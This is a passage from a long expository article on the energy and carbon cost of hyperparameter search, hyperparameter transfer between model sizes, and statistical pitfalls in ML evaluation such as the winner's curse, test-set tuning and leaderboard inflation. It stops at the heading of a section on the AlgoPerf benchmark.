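| Tuning it for a new data set | 24 | 2,880 | $118 | $1,238–$4,205 |
| Whole project | 4,789 | 239,942 | $9,870 | $103,000–$350,000 |

At the assumed price of 12 cents per kWh, the $9,870 electricity bill covers about 82,000 kWh, which at the US average emission rate produces 78,468 pounds (35.6 tonnes) of CO2e. Training one model emitted 39 pounds, so a paper that reported only the final training run would have left out about 99.95% of the emissions.

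This conversion uses an average PUE and an average grid carbon intensity instead of the team's own, which could put the result off by a factor of two or so. The number of GPU-hours is much more reliable, because the team recorded it. The larger doubt is whether the project was typical, since it won a best-paper award and another team might have tried far fewer ideas.

Strubell and colleagues recommended that authors report how long their models take to train and how sensitive they are to hyperparameters. They said that reporting tuning time could also reveal when a paper's baselines had been tuned less than its new method, the problem that Melis and colleagues had found in language modelling. They also asked software developers to make random and Bayesian search easier to use, since researchers in natural language processing rarely used either and mostly relied on grid search.

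### The case for Green AI

A month later, Schwartz and colleagues turned these concerns into a proposal for how researchers should judge one another's work. They argued that steady gains in accuracy take exponential increases in model size, data or number of experiments. Moving from one well-known image network to another, for example, increased computation by almost 35% and accuracy by half a percentage point. Yet the field rewards the gain in accuracy and ignores the added computation. In a sample of 60 papers from three leading conferences, the share that aimed mainly at accuracy ranged from 75% to 90% across the conferences. At the two most experimental conferences, only 10% and 20% of the sampled papers claimed a gain in efficiency.

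A well-funded laboratory can therefore buy a better result, a practice that Schwartz and colleagues call "Red AI". They objected that it raises emissions and shuts out researchers who cannot afford the compute. They wanted reviewers to credit efficiency as well as accuracy, and authors to publish a tuning curve and the total work behind each result, including every tuning run. They described this approach, "Green AI", as an option rather than a rule, and accepted that expensive research had taught the field a good deal.

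To make efficiency a criterion, Schwartz and colleagues needed a way to measure it. They considered carbon, but emissions vary with where and when an experiment runs. Electricity use and running time depend on the hardware. They chose the number of floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications a program performs, because it is the same on any machine. They acknowledged that this count leaves out memory use and that two implementations of one model can need very different amounts of work.

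Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues at Google (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, agreed that efficiency should be a criterion for publishing research that needs a lot of computing. But in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022), the same group rejected the number of operations as the measure, because fetching a number from main memory takes about 6,000 times as much energy as one 16-bit operation on it. An automated search had also found models that ran faster while performing 2.4 times as many operations. Machine learning accounted for 70% to 80% of the floating-point operations at Google but less than 15% of its energy use.

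This is a good reason not to convert operation counts into carbon. It matters less for comparing two algorithms developed on different hardware, which is what Schwartz and colleagues mainly wanted to do. A paper can easily report both operations and energy.

Patterson and colleagues estimated that flights to two large machine-learning conferences in 2019 caused 10 to 100 times the emissions of training all the models in their paper. This doesn't show that the emissions are too small to worry about, because the comparison counts a handful of final training runs and leaves out the searches behind them, which Strubell and colleagues had found to cause most of the emissions.

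The most awkward objection to Green AI is that its two aims, lower carbon emissions and wider access to research, may conflict. Schwartz and colleagues hoped that more people would be able to do this research, but if training becomes cheaper, more people will do it, and total energy use may rise. Patterson and colleagues raised this possibility in a footnote of the 2021 paper, but preferred that risk to continuing with inefficient models.

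### How the estimate came to be 88 times too high

The 2021 Google paper also recalculated the emissions of the Evolved Transformer search. Everyone who had run the search co-wrote the paper, so they knew what hardware they had used and where. The recalculation revealed two kinds of error in the 284-tonne estimate.

The larger one concerned what the search had computed. To save time and money, the team had searched on a proxy task, a smaller version of the real one, and enlarged only the winning designs. The proxy started from the standard Transformer, which takes 2.3 times less computing per step than the large one. It also used batches of 4,096 word pieces instead of 32,768, which cuts the computing per step by another factor of eight. Together these differences reduce it by a factor of 18.7.

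The remaining error came from the equipment. Strubell and colleagues assumed a general-purpose GPU in an average American data centre, but the search ran on Google's TPU v2 chips, which are designed for machine learning, in a data centre in Georgia.

| Correction | Factor | Estimate after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 estimate | | 284 tonnes |
| Smaller network in each trial | 2.3 | 122 tonnes |
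| Smaller batches | 8 | 15.2 tonnes |
| TPU v2 chips instead of P100 GPUs | 3.3 | 4.6 tonnes |
| PUE of 1.10 instead of 1.58 | 1.4 | 3.2 tonnes |
| Georgia's electricity instead of the US average | 1.0 | 3.2 tonnes |

The actual search used 7.5 MWh of electricity (32,633 TPU-hours × 0.208 kW × 1.10), which produced 3.2 tonnes of emissions at 0.431 kg per kWh. Cleaner electricity did not contribute to the correction, because Georgia's was about as carbon-intensive as the national average.

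The table in the 2019 paper already showed signs of the error. It listed the search twice, once as 274,120 hours on eight GPUs and once as 32,623 hours on a single TPU, with the TPU's power column left blank because Google had not published the figure. These rows imply that one TPU did the work of 67 GPUs, but a TPU was actually only about 3.6 times as fast as a GPU. The remaining factor of 18.7 arose because the TPU row used the running time of the small network, while the GPU row used that of the large one. With the power draw that Google later published, the TPU row would have given about 4.6 tonnes of CO2e, even at the average PUE and grid intensity used in the 2019 paper.

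Patterson and colleagues admitted that the information needed for a correct estimate was scattered across several subsections of the search paper, and they did not blame the mistake on carelessness. They used the episode to argue that teams should publish their own energy figures.

Other writers then made a much larger error by taking the same 284 tonnes for the emissions of training one Evolved Transformer, when it was an estimate for the whole search that found it. According to Patterson and colleagues, training the medium-sized Evolved Transformer takes 120 TPU-hours, costs about $40 and emits 2.4 kg, so these writers overstated the emissions by a factor of about 120,000. The 2019 paper may have encouraged the error, because its summary table put the search under the heading "Training one model".

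### What the correction leaves standing

The correction does not affect the grammar project's figure, which came from the project log and required no guess about what had been run. In 2019 the architecture search appeared to have emitted eight times as much as the grammar project. After the correction, the grammar project, which used ordinary grid searches on ordinary GPUs, emitted about 11 times as much as the architecture search.

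The claim that searching takes far more energy than training also holds after the correction. Even at 3.2 tonnes, the search emitted about 1,300 times as much as one training run of the model it selected.

Patterson and colleagues replied that this is the wrong comparison, because a team searches once and many people can then train the architecture it finds. Google had used the Evolved Transformer for Meena, a chatbot whose training emitted 96 tonnes. Patterson and colleagues estimated that training Meena with an ordinary Transformer would have emitted 48.5 tonnes more, 15 times the emissions of the search. They did not derive that figure in detail, but the 25% energy saving they gave for translation would imply a saving of about 32 tonnes for Meena, still ten times what the search emitted.

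The argument holds for a search whose result others reuse, but not for most hyperparameter tuning, where a team finds good settings for one model on one data set and nobody else trains that model.

Patterson and colleagues conceded that the final training run does not reflect a project's total development compute. They still suggested that papers concentrate on the final run, because outsiders cannot check claims about preliminary work, and that researchers might work out rules of thumb for the rest. As a first indication, they cited a Google project whose exploration took about as much computing as its final training. In the grammar project, the ratio of exploration to final training was about 2,000 to 1. Rules of thumb are of little use when the ratio varies this much, so readers still learn more from an unverified total than from a verified final run alone.

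### Why a small network can stand in for a large one

The proxy task accounted for most of the 88-fold error, and it is also the most effective way to reduce the compute that searches need. But it works only if settings that do well on a small network also do well on a large one, and they often don't when the networks are set up in the usual way. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) found in *Tensor Programs V* that the best learning rate for a simple image classifier shifted by about a factor of ten as they widened the hidden layers from 256 units to 8,192. At the small network's best learning rate, the large one performed very badly or failed to train.

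They explain the cause with the simplest possible network, which has one input, $n$ hidden units and one output. Let $U$ be the list of $n$ weights from the input to the hidden units and $V$ the list of $n$ weights from there to the output, so that the output is $f(x) = (V \cdot U)\,x$. Standard practice draws each entry of $U$ at random with variance 1 and each entry of $V$ with variance $1/n$. One SGD step with a learning rate of 1 changes $V$ to $V + \theta U$ and $U$ to $U + \theta V$, where $\theta$ depends on the data. The output becomes

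$$f(x) = (V \cdot U + \theta\, U \cdot U + \theta\, V \cdot V + \theta^2\, U \cdot V)\,x$$

$U \cdot U$ is the sum of $n$ squares that average 1, so it is about $n$, while $V \cdot V$ is about 1. A single step therefore changes the output by roughly $\theta(n+1)$. That is $257\theta$ for a network with 256 units and $8{,}193\theta$ for one with 8,192, about 32 times as much, so a learning rate that suits the narrow network makes the wide one overshoot.

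Dividing the learning rate by $n$ brings the $U \cdot U$ term down to $\theta$, but it also shrinks the $V \cdot V$ term to $\theta/n$. The $V \cdot V$ term comes from the change to $U$, so in a wide network the first layer would almost stop learning.

Yang and colleagues rescale each layer separately instead. In the example, they draw the entries of $V$ with variance $1/n^2$, multiply the learning rate for $V$ by $1/n$ and multiply the one for $U$ by $n$. The two terms become

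$$\frac{\theta}{n}\, U \cdot U \approx \theta \qquad \text{and} \qquad \theta n\, V \cdot V \approx \theta n \cdot \frac{1}{n} = \theta$$

Now the step changes the output by about $2\theta$ at any width, and both layers contribute. They call this scheme the maximal update parametrization, or μP, and derive equivalent rules for larger networks. With Adam, for example, doubling a network's width halves the learning rate on its hidden layers and leaves the rate on its input layer unchanged. A researcher sets up a small and a large network this way, tunes the small one, and copies its settings to the large one.

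They do not fully explain why this is useful in practice. The small network must be wide enough for its best settings to match the large network's, but it must also perform much worse, or there would be no reason to train the large one. In their experiments, the best settings stop changing at a much smaller width than performance does. They call this a theoretical puzzle and leave it open.

Yang and colleagues tested the practical benefit on German-to-English translation, using a full model with 40 million weights and a proxy with 4 million. With the same amount of computing, they could run 5 random trials on the full model or 64 on the proxy, and they repeated each search 25 times. The median search scored 35.00 when they tuned the full model and 35.33 when they tuned the proxy (higher is better). The gap was much larger at the 25th percentile, where the scores were 33.62 and 35.27. Copying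 the proxy's settings without the rescaling made training diverge. With equal numbers of trials, tuning the full model was slightly better, so the proxy's advantage came from the extra trials it allowed.

### Tuning a 6.7-billion-parameter model for 7%

The best-known test used a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, with 6.7 billion parameters (weights). Yang and colleagues built a proxy by cutting the width from 4,096 to 256, which left about 40 million parameters. They ran 467 random trials on it, varying the learning rate, the scale of the initial weights and four other settings. In 350 trials the proxy trained on 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) each, and in the other 117 on 16 billion each, compared with 300 billion planned for the full model.

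The computing needed to train a Transformer is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the search took this share of the full training run:

$$\frac{0.04 \times (350 \times 4 + 117 \times 16)}{6.7 \times 300} = \frac{130.9}{2{,}010} \approx 0.065$$

with all quantities in billions. They round this to 7%. Without the proxy, 7% would not have paid for even one full trial. Using a smaller model made each trial 168 times cheaper, and training on fewer tokens made the average trial another 43 times cheaper.

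The 7% is a share of floating-point operations, so the objection to that measure applies here too. Yang and colleagues note that small models use a GPU inefficiently, so the search's share of the energy was probably higher than 7%.

The tuned model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a new run with GPT-3's original settings, and did about as well overall as the published 13-billion-parameter version. Yang and colleagues disclose two differences between the runs that may explain some of the gain. Their new baseline mistakenly used an older way of representing the positions of words. They also trained the tuned model in 32-bit arithmetic because it kept failing in 16-bit, and they did not have the resources to repeat the baseline in 32-bit. The tuned settings could not be compared with the best ones for the full model, because nobody had run a search at that size.

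A test on BERT, another language model, had a cleaner baseline, which Yang and colleagues describe as well tuned. Running 256 trials on a 13-million-parameter proxy took about as much computing as training the 350-million-parameter BERT-large once. The resulting settings lowered BERT-large's test loss from 1.731 to 1.683.

### Where transfer breaks down

Yang and colleagues noted that dropout and weight decay do not transfer well, because the right amount depends on the quantity of data as well as the size of the model. They also noted that their theory covers only width. In their experiments, settings carried over to deeper networks, longer training and larger batches too, within the ranges they tried, but the best scale for the initial weights did not carry over well to deeper networks.

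Later work has mostly narrowed the claim to width. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves that the best learning rate carries over between widths for networks without activation functions, and its experiments suggest the same for ordinary networks. It also finds that the best learning rate seems to fall with depth. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), which proposes a rival method, tuned a learning rate on a small image model and used it for larger ones. The rate transferred well to wider models of the same depth, but a much deeper model learned poorly, and its test accuracy stalled midway through training. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) concludes that settings need further rescaling when the batch size or training length changes, and provides rules for each.

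Even for width, μP may work for a different reason from the one its inventors gave. It assumes that updates line up with a layer's inputs while the weights do not. If so, the same percentage change in the weights has a larger effect in a wide layer than in a narrow one, and wide layers need smaller percentage changes. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, measured this while training language models and found that the difference between wide and narrow layers disappeared soon after training began. From then on, both needed the same percentage change at each step.

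Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, can provide this. Once the weights have settled to a steady size, their percentage change per step depends only on the product of the learning rate and the weight decay. Raising the weight decay by the same factor by which μP lowers the learning rate keeps that product the same at every width. In tests on a model with a billion parameters, learning rates transferred well with this adjustment and poorly with ordinary weight decay. Kosson and colleagues conclude that μP acts mainly as a gentle start to training, and that a longer warm-up can largely replace it. A team can still tune on a small model, but it may get a bad result if it copies the learning-rate rule without adjusting the weight decay. This matters in practice because variants of μP are common in language models with published recipes.

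The strongest challenge to μP concerns scale. In *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained language models of four sizes, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, with seven learning rates, and fitted a formula that predicts the best rate from model size and training data. They then trained models of 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, using either the formula's learning rate or settings that μP carried over from a 2-billion-parameter proxy. The models that used the formula's rate did consistently better on tests of general knowledge in English and Chinese. The 4-billion-parameter model differed from the proxy only in width, which is the case that μP's theory covers.

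Their formula also suggests that the best learning rate in a short proxy run will be too high for the full run, because the best rate falls by about 22% each time the training data doubles. Yang and colleagues had checked for this by comparing trials of 4 billion and 16 billion tokens. The same settings did well in both, but the full run was almost 20 times longer than the longer trials.

Fitting the formula takes a lot of computing, however. If Zhou and colleagues ran every learning rate at every size on the 120 billion tokens they used for each model, the 28 runs took about nine-tenths as much computing as training the 12-billion-parameter model. That is far more than 7%, although a team can reuse the formula for later models of the same design. Zhou and colleagues also tested only two large models, both of a kind that activates a small part of the network for each token. Tuning on a proxy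 is still much better than guessing for a team that can run only a small search, but the team should expect to check the learning rate again at a larger size.

### Has training's footprint levelled off?

In 2022, Patterson and colleagues made a forecast. If everyone in machine learning adopted good practice, the total carbon footprint of training would level off and then shrink before the end of the decade. They had four practices in mind:

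| Practice | Reduction |
|---|---|
| More efficient model designs | 5 to 10 times less computing |
| Chips built for machine learning | 2 to 5 times less energy |
| Efficient cloud data centres | 1.4 to 2 times less energy |
| Locations with clean electricity | 5 to 10 times less carbon |

Multiplied together, the best-case reductions cut energy by a factor of 100 and carbon by a factor of 1,000. As an example, they compared training the 2017 Transformer on a GPU in an average data centre with training a 2021 design of the same quality on Google's newest chips in a region with clean electricity. Energy fell by a factor of 83 and emissions by a factor of 747. As further evidence, they reported that machine learning used between 10% and 15% of Google's energy in one week of April in each of 2019, 2020 and 2021, even though the company's use of it had grown.

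That evidence was weaker than it seemed, because a steady share of a growing total also grows. Google's total energy use rose 26%, from 12.2 TWh (billion kWh) in 2019 to 15.4 TWh in 2020.

Google's electricity use has grown much faster since then, reaching 43.6 TWh in 2025, 2.8 times the 2020 figure (New Project Media, *Google's global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year*). S&P Global (2026) reports that consumption by its data centres rose by 38.4% in 2025 and attributes most of the growth to AI. Even if machine learning still used only 15% of Google's energy, its consumption would be nearly three times the 2020 level.

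Carbon is harder to judge. Google's *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* says that the company's operational emissions fell by 2% in 2025, while Holmberg (2026), in *Google, Amazon emissions rise sharply, driven by AI boom*, reports a 16% rise in its carbon emissions. The figures seem to differ mainly because the operational one leaves out emissions from suppliers and other indirect sources, including equipment manufacturing. Those indirect emissions rose by 25%. Patterson and colleagues' forecast also left out manufacturing, though they warned that making computing equipment was likely to be a bigger climate problem than running machine learning.

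The operational figure also depends on how Google counts the clean electricity it buys. S&P Global puts the carbon-free share of Google's data centres' electricity at 66% in 2024 and 65% in 2025. Total consumption rose by 38%, so electricity from other sources must have risen by about 40%, from roughly 10 to 15 TWh. Trellis' *Google's AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals* reports Google's estimate that its 2025 emissions would have been five times higher without its clean-energy contracts and its work on efficient hardware and software.

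Worldwide figures follow the same pattern. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy use, reports in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* that the power needed for each AI task is falling at a rate unprecedented in the history of energy, while data centres' total demand rose by 17% in a year. Demand from centres that specialise in AI rose by 50%, according to the trade publication Enlit. AI tasks have become more efficient, as Patterson and colleagues expected, but people have used the gains to run more of them.

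All these totals include running finished models as well as training them, so they can't be used to test a forecast about training directly. Two studies come closer. *Counting Carbon* (2023) examined 95 models published over nine years and found no consistent rise in training emissions within each task. For machine translation, emissions peaked in 2019 and then fell. This gave the forecast some early support, although the sample may not represent the field. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) found the opposite for language models, with growth continuing despite strategies for reducing carbon. It adds that replacing hardware often, one way to gain efficiency, moves part of the environmental damage to manufacturing and mining.

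The forecast depended on everyone adopting good practice, and it covers the whole decade, so nobody can call it wrong yet. But in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA projects that AI-focused data centres will use three times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025. If training keeps its present share of that electricity, its operational emissions can stay at their 2025 level only if the carbon emitted per kilowatt-hour falls by two-thirds by 2030.

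## 2021 to 2026: noise, and tuning on the test set

A larger search uses more energy. It also adds more luck to the winning configuration's validation score, so that score tends to be too high. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

### How much luck adds to the best score

Suppose a team trains 30 models that all have a true accuracy of 80%, and scores each on 1,000 validation examples. Each measured accuracy varies by chance around 80%, with a standard error of

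$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{1000}} \approx 0.0126$$

or 1.26 percentage points. The best of 30 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.04 standard deviations above the mean. If the models' errors were independent, the winner would therefore score about 82.6% and look 2.6 points better than it is.

The inflation grows slowly with the number of models, and would be about 2 points with ten models and about 3 points with a hundred. It falls faster with more data, to about 0.8 points for 30 models scored on 10,000 examples.

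In practice the errors are not independent, because all 30 models answer the same 1,000 examples. If the validation set happens to contain many blurred photographs, all 30 scores fall. Luck that all the models share doesn't change which one wins, so only luck that differs between models inflates the best score. Two independent models with 80% accuracy would disagree on 32% of the examples (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), with one right and the other wrong. Models trained on the same data with slightly different settings disagree much less often. If each pair disagreed on only 8%, the noise that differs between models would halve, and so would the inflation, to about 1.3 points.

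Real trials also differ in quality. A model that is five points ahead of the rest is selected because it is better, so its score is inflated very little. The inflation is largest when several trials are nearly tied, which is common at the end of a search.

The winning configuration's score on a separate test set is not inflated in this way, but it is still noisy, and the noise has several sources besides the choice of examples.

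### Measuring the noise

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured the effects of five sources of randomness: the sample of data, random alterations to the training examples, the initial weights, dropout and the order of the training data. They varied each source 200 times while holding everything else fixed. They did this on five tasks, which were classifying images, outlining objects in images, two language tasks, and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune system molecule.

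The sample of data caused the most variation. The initial weights generally caused less than half as much variance, although they are often the only thing researchers change when they repeat an experiment. On the three classification tasks, the standard-error formula above roughly predicted the variation from the data, which suggests that most of it came from the limited size of the test sets.

To measure the noise from the hyperparameter search, they then held everything else fixed and ran 20 independent searches of up to 200 trials with each of three methods: random search, Bayesian optimization, and grid search with slightly shifted ranges. On average, results varied about as much between search runs as between different initial weights. Two teams that follow the same search procedure on the same data can therefore report different scores. The total noise was about as large as the typical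 improvement over the best published result.

The ideal way to average out the noise is to repeat the whole process, including the search, with a new data split each time. This takes too much compute for most teams, so they usually search once and retrain the winning settings many times. With 100 trials per search and 100 repeats, the ideal method takes about 10,000 training runs, while searching once takes about 200.

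The shortcut gives a biased estimate because all of the repeats share one set of hyperparameters. If those settings happened to suit the data split used in the search, every repeat is off in the same direction. For $k$ repeats, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{V}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho V$$

where $V$ is the variance of one result and $\rho$ is the average correlation between results. The first term shrinks as $k$ grows, but the second approaches $\rho V$. With $\rho = 0.5$, even a thousand repeats are no better than two fully independent searches.

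Varying more things between repeats lowers $\rho$. Bouthillier and colleagues tried this with 100 repeats. When only the initial weights varied, the average was at best as precise as the average of two complete searches. When everything except the search varied, it was as precise as the average of 2 to 100 complete searches, depending on the task. This shortcut took 21 hours of computing, about 51 times less than the 1,070 hours the ideal method took. It remains poor on some tasks, but varying everything takes no more compute than varying only the initial weights, so a team that already repeats its runs has little reason not to do it.

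### Deciding whether a method is better

Bouthillier and colleagues also proposed a test for comparing two methods, A and B. The researcher trains both on the same series of random data splits. The share of splits on which A wins estimates $P(A > B)$, the probability that A outperforms B in a single run. The researcher then computes a confidence interval for this probability by resampling the pairs of results, and concludes that A is better if the interval's lower end is above 0.5 and its upper end is above 0.75. The first condition rules out results that chance could easily explain, and the second rules out differences too small to matter.

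They simulated pairs of methods with the noise levels they had measured, and compared the test with two common rules. They used 50 runs per method for the two rules that need repeats.

| Rule | Wrongly declares a winner | Misses a real improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Compare one run of each method | about 10% | about 75% |
| Compare averages, and require a gap as large as a typical published improvement | under 5% | about 90% |
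| Probability of outperforming | about 5% | about 30% |

The second rule does badly mainly because its threshold is too high. It requires an average lead of about two standard deviations of a single run, the size of a typical published improvement. A method that wins 75% of the time has an average lead of just under one standard deviation, so the rule misses most such methods however many runs a team averages. Bouthillier and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that a t-test avoids the problem by adjusting its threshold to the noise.

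Their own test is fairly lenient. If A wins 33 of 50 splits, the best estimate of $P(A > B)$ is 0.66, with a confidence interval from about 0.53 to 0.79. A passes, even though the estimate is well below 0.75. Researchers should report the estimate along with the test result.

### Does tuning on the test set matter?

Machine-learning textbooks forbid choosing hyperparameters on the test set, because the reported score is then partly due to luck. Some researchers regard the practice as close to fraud, but it is common, partly because some benchmark organisers withhold the real test labels. Researchers who use ImageNet treat its validation set as the test set, and PyTorch's official ImageNet example keeps whichever checkpoint scores best on it. The published recipe for RoBERTa, a language model from Facebook, does the same on GLUE, a collection of language tasks.

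Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured how much harm this does. They compared eight models on each of five benchmarks: MNIST-1D (a small artificial data set), CIFAR-10 and three GLUE tasks. For each model on each benchmark they ran 30 searches, each with a new random data split and 30 random configurations, which included the seed for the initial weights. The 36,000 training runs, 7,200 per benchmark, took about 8,000 GPU-hours.

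They scored every trained model on a validation set and a test set of the same size, then picked the best model by each score. Both picks came from the same 30 models, so the difference between their test scores isolates the effect of tuning on the test set.

The test-picked model is the best of the 30 on the test set, so it can never have the lower test score. Fregonara and colleagues counted a model as overfitted once this advantage appeared often enough to be statistically detectable, which took at most 3 configurations on four benchmarks and about 15 on CIFAR-10. This criterion is easy to meet because the advantage cannot be negative, so the size of the gain is more informative. The gains below are averages over the eight models.

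| Benchmark | Test examples | Average gain from tuning on the test set | Models that moved up when only they did so | Models that moved up when all eight did so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 1.1 points | 3 of 8 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.1 points | 1 of 8 | 0 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 509 | 1.8 points | 5 of 8 | 0 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 750 | 1.3 points | 5 of 8 | 1 |
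| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 1,763 | 0.6 points | 4 of 8 | 1 |

The gains are larger on smaller test sets, as expected from the worked example, but they are mostly luck. On 2,000 new images that other researchers had collected to match CIFAR-10, the models picked on the test set averaged 86.12% accuracy and those picked on the validation set averaged 86.16%.

The fourth column shows an unfair comparison, in which one model is tuned on the test set and its rivals on the validation set. This changed the ranking for 18 of the 40 models. On MNIST-1D, RTE and MRPC, it would have put the second-best model first. Fregonara and colleagues cite a similar result from Koleiev and colleagues (2026), who deliberately tuned one model on the test set of a drug-property benchmark and found that it rose into the top ranks.

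Tuning all eight models on the test set barely changed their rankings. Only two pairs of adjacent models swapped places, and the gaps between them were 0.30 and 0.14 points, far less than the variation between runs. The top model on each of the five benchmarks stayed the same. The rankings probably held because every model had 30 configurations and the same test set, so all of them gained by similar amounts.

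This is good evidence that a ranking can stay the same under test-set tuning if every team tunes to the same extent. Published comparisons generally don't meet that condition, because nobody enforces equal budgets. A team that tried 300 configurations on the test set would gain more than one that tried 30, and Fregonara and colleagues did not test this case.

The stable rankings are also averages over 30 data splits, while a typical paper uses one. On a single split, tuning all eight models on the test set instead of the validation set reordered between 1.0 and 3.6 of the 28 model pairs on average. Changing the split without test tuning reordered about twice as many. Noise from the choice of split therefore makes a single-split ranking unreliable even without test tuning.

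Fregonara and colleagues also report that the average gain from tuning on the test set was smaller than the standard deviation between runs for 35 of the 40 models. This comparison makes test tuning look more harmless than it is, because the gain always favours the method tuned on the test set, whereas noise between runs can favour either method and averages out over repeats.

Their searches drew each configuration independently. They point out that Bayesian optimization, or a person who looks at the test score before choosing the next setting, could overfit more. They argue that authors who tune on the test set should say so and compare their results only with others obtained in the same way, but they do not want the practice to become normal. The textbook rule against this still holds for anyone who wants to know how accurate a model really is, or who compares a method tuned on the test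 set with one that was not.

### Prompt tuning and the winner's curse

A team can also raise a language model's score without training it, by trying different instructions and worked examples in the prompt. Each prompt is then like a trial in a hyperparameter search. Testing a prompt takes much less compute than training a network, so a team can easily try dozens.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) simulated two equally good systems whose prompts all had a true accuracy of about 60% on 500 questions. One system always tried 3 prompts, while the other tried between 3 and 50. Each system's reported result was its best score on the questions used to choose its prompt.

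| Prompts tried by the second system | Inflation of its score | How often it beat the first system |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 points | 48% |
| 5 | 2.3 points | 62% |
| 10 | 3.1 points | 76% |
| 20 | 3.7 points | 86% |
| 50 | 4.0 points | 94% |

The last column closely follows the rule for two equally good methods with unequal budgets, which gives 50/53, or 94%, for the bottom row. The inflation is smaller than the 4.9 points or so that independent errors would add with 50 prompts, because in the simulation a hard question was hard for every prompt.

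Ordinary confidence intervals do not solve the problem. In a related simulation with 50 equally good prompts, a 95% interval around the highest score contained the true value only 49% of the time, and every interval that missed was too high.

Zhang and colleagues propose a correction called SIREN. It starts after the search has finished, with a fixed shortlist of prompts and a set of questions the search did not use.

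1. Split the questions at random into two halves.
2. Score every prompt on the first half, and turn the scores into weights, with more weight for better prompts.
3. Compute the weighted average of the prompts' scores on the second half.
4. Repeat with new random splits, ten in the main experiments, and average the results.

SIREN computes a confidence interval by randomly reweighting the questions many times, which avoids rerunning the search. It weights the prompts instead of picking one winner because the winner can change from one split to the next when two prompts are nearly tied, which makes the intervals too narrow. In simulations, 95% intervals contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time when one winner was picked, and at least 93.7% of the time when the prompts were weighted.

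With 50 equally good prompts, SIREN's estimate was within about 0.3 points of the truth. Its results on real models are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues tuned prompts for 11 language models on mathematics and law questions, using two tuning methods and four budgets, for 176 cases in all. They compared each reported score with a reference value and used the score to judge whether tuning had beaten the default prompt. The best prompt's score was 1.0 to 3.1 points too high on average, depending on the subject and tuning method. It led to the right conclusion in 109 cases, and SIREN's estimate did so in 167.

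But the reference was the performance of SIREN's own weighted mixture of prompts, and in these experiments the weights were almost equal. Each prompt's weight is proportional to $e^{s/\tau}$, where $s$ is its accuracy as a fraction and $\tau$ was set to 1, so a prompt with 35% accuracy gets only about 1.1 times the weight of one with 25%. The mixture therefore performs much like an average prompt from the shortlist, and much of the apparent inflation is just the difference between that average and the best prompt, which a team would normally deploy.

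An appendix to the paper judges each method by the rule it actually describes. On that basis, the best prompt's score was only 0.22 points too high, and it gave the right answer in 165 of the 176 cases, the same number as SIREN. The 0.22 is probably an underestimate, because the check made its new data by randomly resampling the same questions and treated each prompt's score on them as its true quality. Any luck in those scores therefore counted as skill.

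In a smaller experiment, Zhang and colleagues tuned one model ten times on law questions. The prompt that the tuner returned averaged 35.2% on new questions, compared with 34.4% for SIREN's mixture. The experiment was too small to show whether the difference is real, but it suggests that SIREN scores a slightly worse system than the one a team would use.

The simplest alternative is to choose the prompt on half the questions and report its score on the other half. This removes the inflation but leaves fewer questions for each step. In the appendix's comparison, this method gave the right answer in only 126 cases. The simulations are strong evidence against comparing best scores from searches of different sizes, but Zhang and colleagues' real-model results do not show how large the winner's curse is in ordinary prompt tuning.

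### Leaderboards

The same selection happens between teams when a public leaderboard ranks their systems by score. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much it inflates the top score. They draw a random subset of a benchmark's tasks, rank all the systems on it, and measure how much higher the winner scores on the subset than on the full benchmark. They average this excess over thousands of subsets and scale it down, since scores on fewer tasks are noisier. Each draw scores every system on the same tasks, so the method accounts for systems' tendency to fail on the same ones.

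On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software-repair tasks, the top two of 173 entries were tied at 79.2% in February 2026. Xu and colleagues estimated that this score was 0.9 points too high, and other ways of drawing the tasks gave 1.1 to 1.2. If all 173 entries had been equally good and their errors independent, the top score would have been nearly 5 points too high. The estimate is much lower because most entries were not close to the top and the entries' errors overlap.

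Even 0.9 points is large compared with the usual gain in the top score. The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those gains were smaller than 0.9 points. The seven were not necessarily luck, since the 0.9 estimate applies to the leaders in February 2026 and each earlier record would need its own. Still, a gain of half a point is weak evidence of a better system.

Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. The two largest values came from benchmarks with only 50 tasks. To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked systems on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The winner's score was off by 2.4 points on average before the correction and 0.7 after it.

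The correction accounts only for the luck of which tasks a benchmark contains, not for inflation from teams that tuned their systems on the public tasks or from models whose training data included the answers. A larger benchmark reduces the inflation from luck, but halving it takes about four times as many tasks.

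## 2023 to 2026: benchmarks that fix the tuning budget in advance

Most of the unfair comparisons described so far arose because each team decided how much to tune. A benchmark can prevent this by fixing the tuning budget before anyone submits a method. Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023) proposed the most thorough version of this idea in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*. Their benchmark, AlgoPerf, compares training algorithms by how quickly they train a fixed set of networks.

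### How AlgoPerf works

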